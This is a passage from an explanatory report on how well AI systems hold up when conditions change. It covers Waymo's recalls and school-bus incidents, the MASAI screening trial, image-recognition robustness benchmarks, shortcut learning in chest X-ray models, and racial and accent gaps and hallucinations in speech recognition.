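On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls over how its cars handle closed freeway lanes and police hand signals. It had no remedy yet for the closed-lane fault beyond keeping the cars off freeways. The hand-signal recall followed a collision in which, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a car obeyed an officer's directions but something then briefly blocked the officer from view. Waymo had finished updating the software for the hand-signal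 fault on 6 November.

Press reports disagree about how many vehicles these recalls cover. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report of 3,871, but that is the figure in the June filing, which covered only fifth-generation systems. Rivers gives 4,488 across the fifth and sixth generations, which is more plausible for November.

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events, so none of them would appear in a comparison of injury crashes. The company can be right about its 95% while the state is right about the hazard. A crash rate averages over everything the cars do, and a driver who is excellent on city streets may still be a menace to a road crew. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, argue on similar grounds that a good average is not enough if a system drives negligently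 in particular situations or shifts risk onto vulnerable people. (Koopman led the drafting of UL 4600.)

The episode was a trial of conditional trust, with mixed results. The regulator withdrew permission before anybody was hurt, which is how the approach should work. But Waymo had restored freeway driving in June, relying on a fix that turned out to be inadequate. The evidence that the fix was inadequate came from cars driving into work sites, where construction crews had not agreed to be part of the test.

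### The school-bus inquiry

Waymo had finished installing its school-bus fix by 17 November 2025. A week later, Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, wrote to the company for the federal road-safety regulator about 19 incidents documented by the school district in Austin, Texas. The district had asked Waymo to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school, which would have narrowed its operating conditions while the evidence was in doubt. Topka asked whether Waymo would agree, and Wilson (2026), in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*, reports that it declined.

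Some of those 19 incidents happened before the fix, but most of the incidents the regulator now knows about happened after it. The regulator's inquiry into the fix covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

A later case had a different cause, a remote assistant's mistake. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. NTSB investigators found that the car sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. A test of the driving software alone would have missed this failure, because the software stopped the car correctly and requested the right information. A safety case also has to cover the assistants, including how well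 they can see the scene and how often they are wrong.

Five human drivers passed the same bus, which is relevant to comparing Waymo's cars with people. According to the filing with NHTSA, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers do this before it decided on a recall. The comparison is less relevant to whether the fix worked, because Waymo had told the regulator that its cars would stay stopped and some did not.

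According to Wilson, Waymo says it has had no citations for passing school buses since March 2026. It also argues that the recall system suits physical repairs better than software that changes every few weeks. The citation record is encouraging, but judging it requires knowing how many school buses Waymo's cars encountered. Part of the period since March was summer holiday, when few school buses run, and a citation requires somebody to see the offence. Frequent software updates make it easier to fix a fault quickly, but after each update the previous record may no longer apply.

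Safety averages over total mileage are also a poor guide to how a car should drive near a school at drop-off time. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. In opening an investigation, NHTSA noted that it was drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. A careful human driver might have hit the child too, but the investigation concerns how a car should drive in those conditions.

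### A randomised trial and a staged permit

Medicine can sometimes avoid the problem of finding a fair human benchmark by running randomised trials. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI. In the standard arm, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI arm, a program called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read those that scored up to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The program mainly determined how many radiologists read each mammogram, and it never cleared a woman by itself.

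Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the final results in *The Lancet*. Their main measure was *interval cancers*, which are found between screenings and include cancers that the readers missed. There were 1.55 per thousand women in the AI arm and 1.76 in the standard arm, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided beforehand to count AI as no worse if the confidence interval's upper end was below 1.20, so it narrowly passed. The trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, but sensitivity was higher with AI (80.5% against 73.8%), specificity was the same (98.5%), and the AI arm needed 44% fewer readings.

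This is better evidence than any comparison of Waymo with human drivers, because the trial randomly assigned women to each kind of screening. It applies to the trial's conditions: one country's screening programme, one AI product, one make of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists. Women joined in 2021 and 2022, but the final results came out in January 2026, by which time the maker had released newer versions. A hospital that buys the current version has to rely partly on the argument that updates have preserved the performance the trial measured.

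Utah has chosen a faster route, giving an AI more independence while patients are already using it. Becker's Hospital Review (October 2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes a state-approved pilot that began on 5 October. An AI from the company Nolla Health prescribes for acne without a doctor's visit, choosing from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. From then until the 500th patient, a physician reviews each decision after the AI has made it. Beyond that point, a physician checks a weekly sample.

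The rule of three shows roughly what these stages can establish. If the physician finds nothing wrong in the first 100 cases, the rule puts the rate of bad prescriptions below about 3%. After 500 cases without a problem, the limit falls to 0.6%. These limits are useful for mild treatments, but a serious mistake that happens once in a thousand patients would have a 61% chance of not occurring among the first 500. A review of the prescription may also miss a skin reaction that develops weeks later.

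After the 500th patient, the case for trusting the system depends almost entirely on how many cases the physician checks. At 20 cases a week, the physician would need 150 weeks without finding an error to show that fewer than one prescription in a thousand was bad. The count would have to start again if Nolla changed the model substantially during that time.

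## Whether image recognition holds up when conditions change

The arguments for broad data and for trust within stated conditions both depend on how much accuracy a model loses when images change without anyone trying to fool it. For photographs of everyday objects, most of the evidence comes from three test sets. ImageNetV2 keeps conditions almost the same as in the original ImageNet, ObjectNet changes how and where people photograph the objects, and ImageNet-C degrades the images.

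### A fresh sample by the same recipe

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built ImageNetV2 by repeating the steps that produced ImageNet's test photographs. They searched the same photo-sharing site, Flickr, for pictures uploaded in a similar period. Paid workers picked the pictures that showed a given object from grids of 48 candidates. At least ten workers saw each candidate, and the share who picked it was its *selection frequency*. For each of the 1,000 classes, the team chose ten pictures whose selection frequencies matched those of the original set.

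Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on new test pictures, and the best model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. The newest models lost slightly less than older ones, and the ranking of models hardly changed. This suggests that the cause was not overfitting to the old test pictures after years of tuning, which should have hurt the newest models most.

Recht and colleagues thought the new pictures were simply a little harder, and offered a simple model of how that could produce such a regular loss. Give each picture a difficulty τ and each classifier a skill s, and let the chance of a correct answer be Φ(s − τ), where Φ is again the normal distribution's cumulative curve. If difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then

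accuracy = Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) ).

Raising μ lowers Φ⁻¹(accuracy) by the same amount for every classifier. The best model's drop in accuracy corresponds to a fall of 0.36 in Φ⁻¹(accuracy). Applying the same fall to two older networks predicts a new score of 61% for VGG-19, which actually scored 62%, and 42% for AlexNet, which scored 44%.

Small choices in building a test set can change how hard it is. On a set made from the ten most frequently picked images in each class, average accuracy was 2.1 points above the original ImageNet score. On a set that matched ImageNet's selection frequencies, it was 11.8 points below. Both sets had correct labels and came from the same pool of Flickr pictures, so the sampling rule caused the difference of about 14 points.

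In 2020, Engstrom and colleagues traced much of the original drop to that matching step. A selection frequency based on about ten workers is a noisy estimate. Poor pictures are common in a raw Flickr search, so some of the new images that seemed to match ImageNet's had received high selection frequencies by chance and were actually less clear. After correcting for this, they found that about 3.6 points of the drop remained unexplained. ImageNetV2 is therefore weaker evidence that models are fragile than it first appeared, but it is still very good evidence that a score depends on the details of how people chose the pictures.

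### Odd angles, fog and blur

Photographs that people share online tend to show chairs upright, from the front, in rooms where chairs belong. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, removed those regularities by paying people to photograph things in their own homes. A phone app named an object and assigned a room, a camera angle and one of 50 rotations at random, then showed an animated box turning into the required position. Nearly 6,000 workers sent in 95,824 pictures, of which the team kept 50,000 across 313 classes. (Many of the rejects were photographs of screens, taken by workers who didn't own the object.)

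On the 113 classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, models published between 2012 and 2018 scored 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet. For one of them, ResNet-152, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst conditions was about 20 points for rotation and about 15 points each for room and camera angle. Restricting the test to the favourable settings brought accuracy most of the way back to ImageNet levels.

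*ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) argues that Barbu and colleagues tested the models unfairly by running them on whole scenes, some with several objects, instead of cropping each picture to the object in question. Cropping recovers some of the lost accuracy, but a large drop remains. The comparison with humans also needs care, because the human score of about 95% comes from only seven people, who answered which objects were present in the scene, a more forgiving task than choosing a single label.

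Barbu and colleagues also tested whether training on ObjectNet pictures would fix the problem, as advocates of broad data would expect. When they retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on these pictures, accuracy rose from 29% to 39% with eight pictures per class, and to only 50% with 64. This is only weak evidence against broad data, because retraining the last layer leaves the rest of the network unchanged and so shows little about a model that has seen varied poses from the start.

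ImageNet-C keeps the original ImageNet photographs and damages them by computer. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, chose 15 kinds of damage, including camera noise, motion blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, and applied each at five levels of severity. To stop the hardest kinds from dominating the score, they divided a model's errors by AlexNet's:

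CE_c = (sum of the model's error rates over the five severities of corruption c) / (the same sum for AlexNet).

The average over the 15 kinds, written as a percentage, is the *mean corruption error*. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better.

ResNet-50 scored 76.7 on damaged pictures, on a scale where AlexNet's score is 100. On undamaged pictures its error rate was 23.9%, which is 55% of AlexNet's 43.5%. Several years of progress had therefore helped noticeably less on damaged pictures than on clean ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich also measured how much the damage raised each model's error rate above its clean rate, and by that measure there had been almost no progress.

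"Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations" asks developers not to train on its 15 corruptions. Earlier experiments had found that a network trained on one kind of blur did not learn to handle other kinds, so a good score after training on the 15 would reveal little about how the network handles other corruptions.

A companion set, ImageNet-P, measures how stable a model's predictions are. It contains short sequences of images that change very slightly from frame to frame, for example by sliding one pixel to the left. Models are scored on how often the predicted label changes. The Uber crash showed that driving systems need this kind of stability.

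### Where newer models stand

Scores on all three sets have risen substantially, and the largest gains came with broader training data. OpenAI's CLIP reached 72.3% on ObjectNet in 2021, while an ordinary ResNet with the same ImageNet accuracy got 32.6%. According to Meta, its DINOv3 model, released in August 2025, scored about 88% on ImageNet, 81% on ImageNetV2 and 79% on ObjectNet, with a mean corruption error of about 20. The gap between ImageNet and ObjectNet scores has therefore shrunk from 40 points to around ten.

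This is good evidence for the data view, at least for photographs of household objects. Such photographs are the easiest case for it because the web has so many of them. X-rays are scarcer, hospitals keep most of them private, and the published collections come from a few places.

### Models that recognised the hospital

Training rewards a model for using any cue that predicts the label, even one unrelated to the task. Researchers call this *shortcut learning* when the cue works in the training data but fails elsewhere. An ordinary test set can't reveal the problem because it comes from the same source as the training data and contains the same cue.

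In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Radiologists mentioned pneumonia in their reports on 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York, 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana. The team measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

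A network trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana. But its AUC was only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. Much of the 0.931 came from telling the two hospitals apart. About 91% of the pneumonia cases in the combined data came from Mount Sinai, compared with 20% of the other X-rays, so a rule that ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image had an AUC of 0.861.

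A network trained to identify the source of an image was correct for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. One cue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right, but most regions of an image were enough by themselves.

To check that the difference in pneumonia rates was driving the effect, the team assembled five training sets of 20,000 patients each, half from each hospital. The overall pneumonia rate was always 5%, and only the split of pneumonia cases between the hospitals changed.

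| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The training set that gave the worst result on the usual test gave the best result in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise, with overlapping confidence intervals, because that collection had only 39 cases of pneumonia. But the rise in the middle column is far too large to be chance, and the team changed nothing else that would make pneumonia easier to see.

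A hospital that trains a model only on its own patients can have the same problem. At Mount Sinai, pneumonia was more common among inpatients than emergency patients, and a network could tell the two groups' X-rays apart with 100% accuracy. The researchers found the reason only after going through images by hand. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency images had been stored with black and white reversed.

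### A million-fold change from one marker

In 2020, dozens of groups rushed to build models that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Many took their positive cases from one collection and their negative cases from another, so anything that distinguished the collections also predicted the disease. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a model in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Its 408 positive images came largely from figures in scientific papers, and its 112,120 negative images came from the NIH. When they tested it on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia in Spain, it lost half its predictive performance.

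The team checked several other possible explanations for the loss. Simpler networks did no better. They also considered whether the published figures showed unusually obvious disease, while some of the Spanish patients had tested positive without visible signs. But the gap remained when the team counted only the cases in which a radiologist had seen evidence of COVID-19.

Swapping the left-right markers between one positive and one negative X-ray raised the model's log odds of COVID-19 for the negative patient by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. Swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size had much smaller effects. This was a single pair of images, chosen to illustrate the point, but a radiologist would be very unlikely to change a diagnosis because of a letter in the corner.

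Testing a model at a hospital that supplied none of its training data would have exposed the problem here, but DeGrave and colleagues found that this isn't always enough, because some shortcuts work in more than one place. The way patients stood at the machine differed between positive and negative cases in both the American and the Spanish data, so part of the performance that carried over to the Spanish data may have had nothing to do with lungs.

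Zech and colleagues describe a worse case. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, and many of the NIH X-rays labelled with the condition also show the tube. A model that had learned to spot tubes could pass tests at any hospital that treats patients this way, but miss the condition in patients who have just arrived and have no tube yet.

Better data collection helps avoid shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, from 2023, describes networks built to respond to one specific cue, such as image sharpness. If such a network can separate a collection's positive cases from its negative ones, the collection contains that shortcut. The method found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a widely used collection assembled by computer scientists, but found neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. It can only find cues that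 someone has thought to test for.

Models that read text as well as images can also use the wording of the question as a shortcut. In *The Illusion of Readiness* (September 2025), Microsoft researchers stress-tested six leading multimodal models on medical benchmarks. The models often chose the right answer even without the image, and changed their answers after trivial changes to the prompt. Newer models may behave differently, but this is easy to test by removing the image. If a model can still pass the benchmark, its score is poor evidence of how well it reads scans.

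### Equal test scores, unequal models

Shortcuts are one result of a more general problem that D'Amour and colleagues named *underspecification* in 2020. A training process is underspecified when it can produce many different models that do equally well on the ordinary test, and nothing in the process favours the one that will still work when conditions change.

A small example shows how this happens. Suppose a model scores an X-ray by adding up two cues, a shadow on the lung (a) and a hospital's marker (b), so that

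score = w₁a + w₂b.

If the shadow and the marker always appear together in the training images, then a = b throughout, and any two weights that add up to 1 give the same scores. At a hospital that doesn't use the marker, b is always 0, so a sick patient's score is w₁. With a threshold of 0.5, a copy of the model with w₁ = 0.8 finds the disease and a copy with w₁ = 0.3 misses it, although the two copies would have scored identically in any test on the original data.

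D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in full-sized networks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training images. The copies scored almost identically on ImageNet's test set but differed far more on some of the corruptions in ImageNet-C, such as pixelation. Networks trained to detect diabetic eye disease also gave similar results on ordinary test images but different results on photographs from a camera type missing from their training data.

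The consistent link between ordinary and shifted accuracy therefore helps little in choosing between two copies of a model with the same score, or in predicting how a product will perform after its vendor retrains it with the same data and code. A hospital that tested last year's version on its own scanner has to test the new one too, even if the vendor's accuracy figure hasn't changed.

### Whether the new conditions were new

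Critics of the data view explain CLIP's success on unusual pictures more simply, by suggesting that it was trained on similar ones. Training sets scraped from the web contain sketches, cartoons, odd angles and blurry photographs, so test images unlike those in ImageNet may resemble those in web data.

In 2023, Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested whether CLIP models outperform ImageNet models on shifted test sets because CLIP's training data contains close matches to the test images. For each image in several of these test sets, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set. They then removed every image from LAION's collection of web images that was more similar to the test image than that picture was. A CLIP model trained on the remaining images had no closer matches to learn from than an ImageNet model would. Its accuracy fell on some of the test sets, but its overall performance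 stayed high, so close matches could explain only part of CLIP's advantage.

The same group ran a stricter version of the experiment in 2024. Removing near matches to the test sketches still leaves many other sketches in the training data, so this time they sorted LAION by style and trained models only on natural photographs. Those models did much worse on drawings and other renditions. The researchers concluded that training examples in the same style as the test images explained a significant portion of CLIP's performance, and that training on web-scale data "merely creates the illusion" of generalising to new domains.

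Defenders of web-trained models can fairly reply that wide coverage was the goal, at least for tasks the web covers well. That coverage doesn't help a hospital that buys a new kind of scanner, because there are no pictures from it on the web yet.

### Stress tests from 2026

Image recognition models lose accuracy even under conditions that are well represented on the web, as Liu and colleagues found with their nine everyday edits. A CLIP model classified 68.4% of unedited ImageNet pictures correctly, 67.3% after changes in contrast and 59.0% after a blur that imitates frosted glass. A classifier built on Meta's DINOv2 classified 86.6% of the unedited pictures correctly and did worst on out-of-focus pictures, at 82.2%. Both models are more accurate on photographs of food, but their losses there were larger. Simulated frost reduced CLIP's accuracy from 92.0% to 79.3% and the DINOv2 classifier's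 from 94.1% to 85.0%, more than doubling the number of mistakes each made.

Liu and colleagues call such models "generally non-robust", which seems harsh for a classifier that loses less than five points on ImageNet under every edit. But a model whose error rate rises from 6% to 15% when there is frost on the lens shouldn't be left to run unattended outdoors. Larger models weren't always more robust either. Within the DINOv2 family, the larger model's internal representations of an image changed less under editing, while within the CLIP family the larger models' representations generally changed more.

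Fixed test sets also get stale, so Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale (2026), in *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone*, automated the search for hard pictures:

1. A language model takes a caption such as "a photo of a dragonfly" and proposes ten changes to the scene, the object's appearance or its company.
2. A filter drops captions that don't read like plausible English.
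3. An image generator draws the rest, and an object detector discards pictures in which it can't find a dragonfly.
4. A ResNet-50 classifies the survivors, and the picture it gets most wrong goes into the test set. Its caption becomes the starting point for another round.

After three rounds of changes, the dragonfly might be sitting on a porcelain teacup in front of a blurred pond, surrounded by tiny planets. In one comparison, the average accuracy of four classifiers was 77.0% after one round, 49.5% after two and 24.0% after three. Across the study, accuracy fell by about 45% on image classification and about 23% on questions about pictures. The generated style did not cause the drop, since accuracy on generated pictures with no added changes stayed within about a point of its usual level or improved.

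Those figures overstate the models' weakness in two ways. The method keeps the pictures that fool a classifier, so the 24% accuracy lies somewhere between an average and a worst case. Some of the pictures are also mislabelled. When seven people checked 699 images, they could not find the labelled object in 79 of the 494 that the detector had accepted, or about one in six. A classifier would probably fail on a picture that lacks the labelled object, so the selection step may well have favoured such pictures. Even so, faulty labels on that scale couldn't account for the whole drop, and the common failures are informative. Adding a hot-air balloon to the scene lowered accuracy by 11.9 points in three models that had played no part in the selection.

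A single accuracy figure can hide changes as well as exaggerate them. Suppose that in fog, 8% of a model's answers go from right to wrong and 5% go, by luck, from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by only three points, although 13% of the answers have changed. Wei and colleagues recommend keeping each picture's results before and after a change together, so that a tester can see which pictures were affected.

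The main example is a system that acts only when its confidence is at least 0.8 and otherwise asks a person. At first it gets two pictures right, one with confidence 0.9 and the other with 0.6. After the conditions change, it gets one right at 0.6 and the other wrong at 0.8. The totals aren't enough to tell which picture is which. The picture the system used to handle alone may now go to a person, while the other has become a confident mistake. Or the picture it used to handle alone may now be the confident mistake, while the other is unchanged. An engineer looking for the fault would start in a different place in each case.

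Paired records also reduce the physical testing needed to find failures. Wei and colleagues applied computer-generated corruptions like those in ImageNet-C to pictures that 44 classifiers had recognised correctly. For each classifier, they ranked the pictures by the probability it still gave the right answer, then checked the ranking against photographs of the same pictures on screens and on paper. Under mild capture conditions, testing the riskiest 20% of pictures found 67% of the failures on screens and 45% of those on paper. Choosing pictures by the classifier's ordinary confidence found 58% and 36%, and choosing at random would find about 20%.

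Artificial damage predicts some real failures, which is encouraging for anyone who can't photograph every object in every kind of light. But on the harshest paper recaptures, the ranking separated failures from successes barely better than chance.

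## Whether speech and behaviour models hold up across people and over time

Speech models must recognise the same words across different accents, voices and rooms, much as image models must recognise a chair from an odd angle. Models that learn from records of behaviour, such as payments or web searches, face a harder problem because the relation between the record and the outcome can itself change, and people sometimes change it on purpose.

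### Word error rate

Word error rate (WER) compares a system's transcript with a careful human one. If the system replaced S words, left out D and added I, and the speaker said N, then

WER = (S + D + I) / N.

Suppose a caller tells the bank "please freeze my card I lost it today" and the recogniser produces "please fees on my card I lost today". It replaced "freeze" with "fees", added "on" and left out "it". Three errors for eight spoken words give a WER of 37.5%. The figure can exceed 100%, because a system can add any number of words.

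Word error rate (WER) counts every word equally. If a recogniser drops the "not" from "do not freeze my card", the WER is only 20%, but the bank gets the opposite instruction. In a medical consultation, a patient may say "mm-hm" for yes and "uh-uh" for no. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, a review of clinical uses, reports tests in which Google and Amazon systems got these sounds wrong more than 90% of the time.

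Average transcription error has fallen greatly since 2005, when the best systems had error rates of 20–30%. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026) puts the best systems at about 4.4%, with about 2% on read speech and 5–12% on spontaneous speech.

### The 2020 audit

*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. It matched 2,141 snippets from each group by speaker age, speaker gender and snippet length. The average word error rate was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. Microsoft's system did best, at 0.27 and 0.15. More than half the words were wrong in the transcripts of 23% of the Black speakers' snippets and 1.6% of the white speakers' snippets.

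The team's tests pointed to pronunciation and rhythm as the cause, rather than vocabulary or grammar. The systems' word lists covered 98–99% of what either group said. Grammar also seemed not to explain the gap. The team could not inspect the commercial language models, but the Black speakers' sentences were, on average, slightly easier for public models such as GPT-2 to predict. The team then compared 206 short phrases that a Black and a white speaker of similar age and the same gender had both said word for word. Error rates were still about twice as high for the Black speakers in most of the systems. The team thought the likely explanation was too little audio from Black speakers in the training data.

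The white speakers all came from California and the Black speakers from the eastern United States, so region might explain some of the gap. Recording quality might too. Li, Cohen and Pakhomov (2024), in *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance*, pointed out that researchers had recorded the interviews in Princeville, North Carolina, on tape. OpenAI's Whisper got 56% of the words wrong on those tapes but 29% in a professionally filmed documentary about the same town. This is a good reason to distrust the Princeville figure, but the gap remains without it. The Washington interviews in the 2020 audit were digital, and their median error rate was still 31%, against 15% and 18% at the two Californian sites.

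### Accents, children, impaired speech and noise

Newer tests control for more factors, including what speakers say. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, used recordings of Americans of different backgrounds reading the same prompts. All nine speech recognition models had their highest error rate for Black speakers. The most accurate model, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, had an error rate of 8.45% for Black speakers and 2.79% for white speakers.

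Whether that counts as progress depends on the measure. The gap in error rates was 16 points in 2020 and is under 6 here, but the ratio has risen from under two to three. The two studies aren't strictly comparable, because read prompts are easier to recognise than spontaneous speech. Ratios can also be very misleading on their own. The model with the smallest relative gap between ethnic groups was an old one that got 41.6% of Black speakers' words wrong and did poorly for everyone else. Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026) used the same recordings in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* and warn that comparing groups on one variable at a time can produce false conclusions.

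In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of accented English. In each set, they compared error rates for a standard American or British accent with those for the accent that had the highest average error. The average gap ranged from 9 to 26 points across the sets. It shrank significantly over the period on only two of them, although advocates of broad training data would expect such gaps to close as training sets grow. On one set of short sentences, Meta's MMS had an error rate 65 points higher than the Whisper model released before it for English speakers whose first language is Nkore, from Uganda.

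MMS was meant to cover more than a thousand languages, so a buyer who wanted English would probably have chosen something else. The study is therefore a better guide to the field than to the best product. Its explanation is still convincing. Of the 61 benchmark tests that developers reported, only 12 accounted for accents, and none of those were for MMS. A new release could therefore become much worse for some speakers without its developers noticing.

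Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, studied individual features of African American English in 10,036 utterances, including the dropped "is" or "are" ("she happy") and the shortened word ending ("tes'" for "test"). Larger or better-trained versions of a speech recognition model made fewer errors overall but did not consistently reduce the effect of either feature.

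Training on data chosen to fill a particular gap can reduce errors. *WaxalNet* (2026) tested spontaneous speech in 19 African languages, and the best ready-made model that covered all of them had an average error rate of 52.3%. Training on recordings from the same collection brought the best result down to 31.5%. But such training can also make a model less accurate on other kinds of recordings. When Li, Cohen and Pakhomov trained Whisper further on the interview collection that included the Princeville tapes, its error rate on the documentary rose from 29% to 82%.

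Several other tests cover speech that standard benchmarks tend to leave out. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026), from the voice-AI company Hume AI, ran 40 recognisers on English clips with different accents and backgrounds. *ChildVox* (2026) used recordings of children talking to a science tutor. *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested recognition of speech from people with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage, though its transcripts date from October 2023. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) compared eleven dictation systems across languages.

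| Speech | Systems | Word error rate | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| English as a second language (Ayllon and colleagues) | Ten best of 40 | 6.6–13.0% | 4.4–7.0%, native speakers |
| English over background noise (Ayllon and colleagues) | Ten best of 40 | 12.5–19.5% | 2.6–4.0%, over music |
| Children with a science tutor (*ChildVox*) | Whisper-Large | 12.8% | |
| Adults with aphasia (Mei and colleagues) | Best and worst of six services | 12% and 17% | 6% and 9%, adults without aphasia |
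| Emirati Arabic (*Beyond Word Error Rate*) | Eleven dictation systems | 49–62% | Under 5%, several European languages |

The Arabic error rates are probably too high, because Arabic dialects have no standard spelling and a correct transcript can differ from the tester's. Even so, 14 of the 21 non-English clips that all eleven systems failed on were Emirati, and changing supplier would not help with those. The choice of system does matter a great deal for whispered English, where at least one system had an error rate above 30% on 13 of the 16 clips.

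For children's speech, *TICL+* (2025) reports error rates of 13–20% for one general model across four collections of recordings. Showing the model a few similar recordings with their transcripts cut errors by up to 53%. For impaired speech, the best entry in *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (2025) reached an error rate of 8.11%, which many people would find usable. The organisers also cite an estimate that the lowest error rates fell threefold between 2008 and 2023 for people with dysarthria, which makes speech slurred or weak, and fivefold for people without it. By that estimate, the ratio between the two groups' error rates grew by two thirds.

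Transcription errors can carry over into decisions about people. Ezema, Chandler and colleagues (2025) used a program to rate the quality of tutors' teaching talk from transcripts of them at work. The program rated Black tutors higher than other tutors when it used human transcripts, but this lead disappeared when it used machine transcripts.

### Words nobody spoke

A speech recogniser like Whisper predicts each word partly from the sound and partly from the words it has already written. When there is little sound, it can rely mainly on those earlier words and produce fluent text that nobody said, which researchers call hallucination.

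Koenecke and another group of colleagues measured how often Whisper invents text in a 2024 paper called "Careless Whisper". According to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), they ran more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of interviews, through Whisper. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that appeared nowhere in the audio. Of these inventions, 38% were harmful, for instance because they described violence or implied a false authority. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) notes that the rate was higher in recordings with long pauses, so people whose aphasia makes them pause are more likely to be affected.

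An invented sentence is usually harder to spot than a garbled word because it reads like a real one, and a doctor who checks the notes a day later has no reason to doubt it. The one per cent rate therefore matters, even though it is small beside the error rates above. WER hardly reflects the problem, and it can't be calculated for a silent clip because N is zero.

Testers play recordings with no speech in them and count how often the system produces text. A 2025 study found that Whisper large-v3 did this for 40.3% of recordings. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, measured 86.9% for the same model on different sounds, so a rate means little unless the test set is known. They cut the rate to 27.3% by adjusting the model's internal signals, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech.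 *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports a reduction of over 80% with no loss of accuracy on real speech.

Newer speech recognisers still produce text when given only noise. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) tested three recent recognisers on noise files. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each produced text for 25.2% of the files, and FunASR did for 29.3%. The paper's own model did so for 4.5%, on a test set its developers built.

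Hallucination on real speech has improved more, but unevenly. Ginjala and colleagues found that Whisper's medium model added 1.5 words for every hundred spoken in Indian-accented English, while the larger large-v3 added 9.6. For "boyd was not always popular with rank and file officers", large-v3 wrote "the 1st day of the" repeatedly. The five newer models, which pass the sound to a full language model, each added fewer than 3.1 words per hundred on the same clips. A bank that upgraded from medium to large-v3 because of its better average would have got worse transcripts for callers with this accent.

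### When habits change

Behavioural models learn patterns from past records, so they are exposed to concept shift, where the same input comes to have a different correct answer. A payment at three in the morning may mean something different next year, because its meaning depends on what else people are doing, whereas the word "freeze" will sound much the same.

From 2008, Google Flu Trends estimated American flu levels from what people searched for. Google had chosen the search terms from 50 million candidates because they matched past official figures. With so many candidates and only 1,152 data points, some terms were bound to fit by chance or because people searched for them more in winter. Lazer and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2014 that the estimates had been too high in 100 of 108 weeks from August 2011. Projecting forward from official figures that were three weeks old would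 have been more accurate.

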